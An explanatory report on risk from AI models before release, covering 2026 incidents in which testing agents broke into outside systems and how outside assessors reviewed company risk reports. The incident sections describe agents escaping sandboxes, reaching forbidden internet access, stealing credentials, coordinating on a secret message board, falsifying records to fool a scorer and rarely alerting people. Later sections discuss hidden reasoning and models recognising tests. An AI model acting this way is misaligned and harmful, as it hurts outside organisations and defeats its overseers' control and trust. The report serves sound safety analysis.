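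Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 1 June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If this continues, a company that withholds a dangerous model may only delay the danger, because someone else will soon publish weights with similar capabilities.

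The delay may be longer for the skills that matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's general comparison is also with released models, so open models are further behind the best internal ones. If a company uses a model for six weeks before releasing it, a four-month gap becomes five and a half months.

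Some users already turn to a more permissive model when one refuses them. In one of the biology cases, an online platform gave scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days. Strict safeguards on one model do little to stop such users if a more permissive model is nearly as good.

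But a delay of several months can give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model, and AISI warned that they have less time as the gap shrinks. Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

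Withholding a model might slow competitors as well as delay the danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that competitors can train models on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of copying its models, both publish their models' weights. If much of open models' progress comes from distillation, keeping a model private would slow that progress and widen the four-month gap. If it comes mainly from their developers' own research, the gap would stay about the same, and the company would gain only a few months.

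## What have incidents during training and testing shown?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked other people's computer systems during tests. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs and work through many steps on its own. Some attacks succeeded and harmed outside organisations, but none came close to a catastrophe. The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

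### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied them with software and was connected to the internet.

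Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

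The agents' persistence turned out badly because many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July and launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the shared service and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They split up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

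The agents also found a way to reach the internet through the shared service. On 10 July one of them discovered working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part.

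OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that other developers download from its site. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

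Hugging Face discovered the attack, locked the agents out on 13 July, and announced the breach on 16 July. It did not know who was responsible and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data.

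OpenAI found the connection after a security alert on 19 July led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The agents had stored files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach. OpenAI went public the next day, ten days after the break-in began.

Most of the attacking agents had stopped well before then. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down but could not identify it, and nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone if they had kept running.

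### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open and tried to break through the shared service to reach them. It failed, but within a few days other agents were leaving each other notes on the service. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around then.

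On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents then sent so much traffic through the service that it crashed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had internet access again a day later. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

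OpenAI already had AI systems that monitored its models' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem), but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved those monitors after learning exactly what to look for.

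The attack took place during testing, but training was also part of the cause, because it had rewarded the kind of behavior that led to the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original, and earned the reward. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed for flaws like this as training went on. Better sandboxes would have made the break-in harder, but they would not have removed the tendency to look for such flaws.

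### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any attempt that had not used the intended weakness. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might hold its code or records of earlier tests.

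The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks without the attack.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, describing attempts to look up answers online as a primary cause. These motives overlap, since an agent might want old records either to understand the scorer or to find solutions. METR and OpenAI both describe cheating on a test, and neither found that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's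 own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

That is only partly reassuring, because the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications were small experiments in deceiving the scorer, and METR saw little sign of attempts to deceive people.

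Some agents went beyond their own tasks by gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, and a few risked failing their own tests to help other agents. This looks somewhat like the instrumental convergence described earlier, but the goal was still to pass a test, and the agents had no evident plan for afterwards.

The transcripts were so long that METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model sometimes accepted the agents' own view of events too readily, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The finding about the scorer is still fairly secure because many messages and quoted passages support it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker because the model could have missed or concealed evidence of deception.

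### Other incidents that summer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to find a flag inside a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Claude then attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise.

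Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

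AISI's incident began two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. On 28 July staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

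The table also includes the earlier misbehavior in training at OpenAI and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, both of which are separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Stage | Was the model public? | Harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs | From 8 May | Training | No | Agents reached the internet and used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials | Staff noticed in late May; OpenAI gave details in August |
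| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Testing | Mostly no; about 5% of agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | Control of internal systems, stolen credentials and private code | Hugging Face stopped it by 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | Testing | No | Administrator control of a research cluster; no effect on customer data | Alert the same day; OpenAI gave details in August |
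| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | Testing | Unclear at the time of the test | Stolen credentials and access to real data | Up to three months; found 24 July, disclosed 30 July |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Between April and July | Testing | Unclear at the time of the test | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Same |
| Anthropic, research model | Between April and July | Testing | No | Break-in at one company | Same |
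| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | Testing by a government body | GPT-5.6 Sol yes; Mythos 5 unclear | None known | Found within three days; disclosed 4 August |

Delays in detecting and investigating incidents varied with what people happened to be watching. Cyber Daily reported that AISI started its investigation within an hour of noticing something wrong. At Anthropic, a break-in could have gone unnoticed since April. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two victims, and neither had detected anything.

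An incident during testing can involve a model that has already been released, because companies and outside evaluators keep testing models after release, often with the public version's safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers behind filters while a less restricted version was attacking Hugging Face. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including this one. That description fits the research model involved, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data into a public dataset.

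Under the definitions used here, a test of a released model does not count as pre-release risk. But it is about as dangerous as a test before release, because the agent has the same abilities and lacks the same safeguards. A company that relaxed its precautions on release day would therefore leave some of the risk unaddressed. Anyone counting pre-release incidents has to decide whether to include these tests. That decision is hard to apply consistently to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic has not said whether the models were public when it tested them.

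### What the incidents say about the share of risk

The incidents prove that containment can fail and that outsiders can be harmed before a model is released. There is still no example this clear for three of the four ways described earlier that a catastrophe could start inside a company. The incidents also cannot show what share of catastrophic risk comes from training and testing.

Anthropic and AISI both reported the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so a rate can be calculated for each. Anthropic found 6 bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 among 122, or about one in 12, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a large collection of tests in which Claude could have gone online. The gap therefore doesn't show that AISI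 was less careful. The rate depends so heavily on the choice of tests that neither figure represents testing in general.

The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count. It could count as 700 incidents, because about 700 agents took part, or as one, because most of them joined only after finding the same message board. If agents influence one another, running twice as many could cause far more than twice as much trouble, or none if no agent happened to start a message board.

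The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the risk. Suppose that each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had the same independent chance of causing one. If something has not happened in *n* tries, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true chance is below 3/*n*, which here is about one in 47,000. If companies carried out 10 million such runs a year (an invented figure), a chance that high would mean more than 200 catastrophes a year. The record therefore rules out only extremely high rates. Most of the 141,006 runs also involved models weaker than the ones that people worry about.

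One of OpenAI's experiments comes closer to comparing the stages. After the attack, the company measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. This early evidence comes from OpenAI itself and covers only one type of behavior, but it suggests that a model can be much more dangerous per run in a test than in a product.

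Even so, most of the total risk could come after release, because customers use a model much more than the company does in testing. If each run were 100 times as dangerous in testing but customers carried out 1,000 times as many runs, use after release would still account for ten times as much of this risk as testing. The experiment also leaves out customers who deliberately use a model to do harm.

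Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI reported one. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May, but the public learned of it only after the company had a much larger incident to explain. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. Until they do, a company that searches hard and publishes its findings will look more dangerous than one that does neither.

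Outside investigators face limits too. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR says it left out nothing important to its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. Its investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which would matter a great deal to an estimate of catastrophic risk.

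Companies may also revise their descriptions of an incident. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later added that its agents had used four accounts on other outside services. A tally made in the first week would therefore have been too low. Dubach regards dated corrections as a strength because they preserve what the company knew at each point.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is no longer hypothetical but do not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report a few days later strengthened the evidence for a pattern. However, all three organisations were running the same sort of test, in which agents are told to hack something and have few safeguards. Break-ins are most likely in such tests, so the incidents reveal little about ordinary training.

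### Dangerous models or poor engineering?

People who accept the same facts still disagree about what went wrong. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that it had no internet access and had set no limits on where to look for the flag. Claude used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and did not deliberately escape from anything. On this view, a person given the same false information might have made the same mistake, and a correct network setting would have prevented the harm.

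AISI's tests had a similar weakness. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. A Country News report called the safeguards around agent testing lax. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. There is little to support that suspicion, since Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and AISI has no models to sell.

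The engineering explanation does not fit some of the evidence well. In all four of its runs against the real company, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. To publish the package, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of how Claude should behave.

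AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, so what they did there did not result from a broken sandbox. AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and a severity it had not expected, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that contained them. OpenAI calls their behavior misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It also says the attack needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents.

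The engineering explanation could be tested by fixing the environment and checking whether the same model then behaves well, and the model explanation by checking whether different models behave differently in the same environment. OpenAI's experiment with its customers' instructions and software supports the engineering explanation, because the change greatly reduced the behavior. AISI gave several models the same task, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which suggests that the model matters too, provided that each model had a similar number of runs. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop, but each faced a different scenario, so Anthropic treats the comparison with caution.

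The disagreement is partly about blame, and matters less for estimating risk. A badly contained agent can do harm only if there is an opening and the agent uses it. Suppose that one test environment in 100 has an opening, and that an agent would misuse one opening in ten. The chance of harm is then one in 1,000 per test, and halving either rate halves it. A company can reduce the risk by repairing its sandboxes or by training its models to stop when they find an opening, and doing both reduces it most.

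But more capable models make the two harder to separate. A weak agent can get out of its environment only if someone leaves a way out, as Irregular and Anthropic did. The agents at OpenAI made their own way out by exploiting flaws that no one there knew about, so an environment that had been safe for earlier models was not safe for them. Good engineering can still contain such agents, but only if it improves at least as fast as their ability to get around it.

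## What have outside assessors and companies' own risk reports found?

Assessors look at past incidents, what AI models are capable of and what would stop them to judge whether AI agents could do something much worse than they already have. The most detailed assessments come from METR, which examined four companies in early 2026, and from Anthropic, which reports on its own models. Both found the immediate danger limited but growing. They did not measure how much of the risk arises before a model is released and how much after.

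### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it in confidence how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which they run without the company's knowledge.

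METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie the work to any release. It had set out this approach in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which described plans for regular assessments of whether the industry poses a near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. An assessment on a fixed schedule can also cover models that a company never releases.

The assessment looked at means, motive and opportunity, as a criminal investigation would, because a rogue deployment needs all three. Means are the harmful actions an agent can take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards.

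METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, as it is when recreating a program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills they would need to stay hidden from people looking for them.

On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start a rogue deployment to get through a difficult task, but there was little sign of a motive to keep it going afterwards. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied and a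 capable attacker could disable or fool it.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

That is some way from a catastrophe, and "plausibly" does not give a probability. The reassuring half of METR's conclusion also depends on the company knowing that it has something to investigate. In July, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents cooperated for days without the leaders in charge knowing about their message board. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment, but it shows that agents can go for days without facing the kind of investigation that METR's conclusion assumes.

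METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second edition appears to have come out by early November, when METR published a deeper study of Anthropic alone.

### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

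Because companies could leave silently, it is hard to generalise from those that stayed. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would see the same four names and might take the findings as typical. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers could not have learned of it from the published report.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the public learned what agents could do across the industry, but not whether one company was much more exposed than the others. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

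### Anthropic's first sabotage report

Anthropic began publishing assessments of its own models' misalignment in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, which they defined as misaligned autonomous action that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. The assessment covered internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It was a rehearsal, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was not capable enough at AI research for the company's safety policy to require such a report.

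METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. In seven of them, the model undermines its developer or escapes the developer's control, for example by sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers. In the other two, it sabotages research at another AI company or decisions in a major government.

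Anthropic's case rested on three claims: Opus 4 made too many mistakes on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The first claim was outdated within months, when METR reported that newer agents could finish projects lasting days or weeks, at least when their work was easy to check.

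METR agreed that the risk was very low but had doubts about the second and third claims. During training, Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model cheating for reward. That might have taught the model to stop cheating, or to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code, and argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows how fast either should fall in such a model.

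METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. Such a model could behave well in every alignment test only because it recognised the test. METR considered significant hidden misalignment of this kind unlikely, and did not think it would create much sabotage risk in a model as limited as Opus 4.

The review improved the report. The number of issues raised fell from 23 in an earlier version to 12 in the final one. Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent.

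However, METR interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. Anthropic also reviewed the text before publication but changed nothing.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader Risk Report on its AI systems and rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "very low". In April it published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which examined the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways people cannot read. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in this report.

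Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", so the new rating looks like a cautious judgement about a borderline case rather than a response to finding a model with a dangerous hidden goal. The report mainly covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

The most important claim in the August report is that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Many of the other claims depend on it, because a clean record is much weaker evidence against severe misalignment if a model can hide its misbehavior.

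Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a model is severely misaligned, and that the company's checks would expose severe misalignment 90% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model is good enough at hiding that the checks would expose it only half the time, the company could see the same clean result when the chance is still about 5%.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic put less weight on one of its reasons for confidence. It had trained models to be misaligned as an experiment, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot, which suggested that it would notice the same thing in a real model. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's July tests, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic listed other ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than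 it believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

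### Facts that surfaced after the ratings

A company can only rate the risks it knows about, and Anthropic learned of two more problems between February and August.

One was a break-in, the fourth incident Anthropic found, which it discovered while assembling transcripts to share with METR after reporting the first three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When the company published its February report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, a version of the model had therefore already gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Knowing this might not have changed the report's conclusion, because Anthropic had again told Claude that it was offline. Still, a report that relies partly on the absence of known incidents is weaker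 if the company has not searched well for them.

Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were at least as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, though it still relies on Claude to detect misbehavior by other versions of Claude.

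The other problem was that between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that after disclosing the eleven-month gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, though to no higher than "low". The original rating was wrong because a safeguard was not working as the company believed, which a better test of the model would not have revealed.

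### Disagreement about automated research

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reports on automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that this part of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

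METR had much better access for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The review accompanied an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have measured.

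Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in its May review that people answer such questions unreliably, so the benchmark scores deserve more weight, though they don't directly measure research speed either.

These findings strengthen the first premise of the successor argument, that a company will hand its research to an unreleased model. They do not fully establish it, because people still control the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The findings also provide no evidence for or against the argument's other premises, such as the claim that a misaligned model would corrupt its successor.

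In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. thezvi also strongly disputed Anthropic's judgment in November that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for automated research. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the speed of progress before AI assistance. METR's estimate ranges from below a doubling to well above it, and AI accounts for only part of the speedup, so the estimate alone does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

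### How independent are the reviews?

Assessors have better access, but the company still has control over what the public learns. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote of the November investigation, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the danger. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take some of the analysis on trust. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the discussion of possible bottlenecks, which is among the most important evidence for how long the acceleration could last.

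Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

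His point about authority is hard to rebut, since Anthropic chose to invite METR and could stop. His point about independence fits METR's record less well. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in one section of the February report and disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold in November. Anthropic also found the January break-in only because it was preparing material for METR. These cases suggest that outside reviewers can help uncover mistakes, even if they cannot force a company to act on them.

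METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic since October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell welcomed the step but said six people could not audit a frontier company. They would have to read a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own tests. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners.

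### Why these assessments do not yield a share

The August Risk Report comes closest to comparing risk inside the company with risk outside it. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage" for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. One reason is that external use of these models is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. The comparison has no numbers and covers only part of the risk from misalignment. The risk of terrorists using a released model to make a weapon is rated separately.

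Companies also keep using models internally after release. Opus 4 was already public when Anthropic assessed it, so any flaw it then introduced into Anthropic's code would count as internal risk in the company's assessment, but not as pre-release risk as defined here. METR's four-company report raises the same problem because it covers companies' internal use of both released and unreleased models.

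Even with matching definitions, the verbal ratings would be too vague to show what share of the risk arises before release. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means a chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 1%, and that an assessor gave this rating both to all pre-release risk and to all release risk. The pre-release share of the total could then be anywhere from about 9%, if pre-release risk were 0.1% and release risk 1%, to about 91%, if those figures were reversed.

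METR's finding about rogue deployments concerns what agents could do in one month of 2026, so it does not show what share of the total risk arises before release. To turn it into a chance of catastrophe, an assessor would also need to estimate how often agents would attempt a rogue deployment, how often a small one would grow into a large one, and how often a large one would end in catastrophe. To calculate the share, they would then need to estimate the chance of catastrophe from misuse by outsiders, theft and failures after release.

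## Does keeping a model inside the company lower the total risk?

Withholding a model keeps it away from outside users, but the company still has the weights, and its staff usually keep using the model. Whether the total risk falls depends on what they do with it while it is withheld. In 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about what attackers might do with the model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worried about how the model behaved.

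### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic therefore decided against a general release. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms restrict use of the model to cybersecurity work.

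Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Before giving them broad access, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to check that it would not damage internal systems. The company had never held such a review before. Four months later, the public still could not use Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic (2026) instead introduced a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

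Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while relying on the model more heavily itself. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, quotes the company as saying that staff had come to use it "quite broadly", often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. They did so because the model seemed unusually reliable. According to the same passage, on the rare occasions when it went wrong, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

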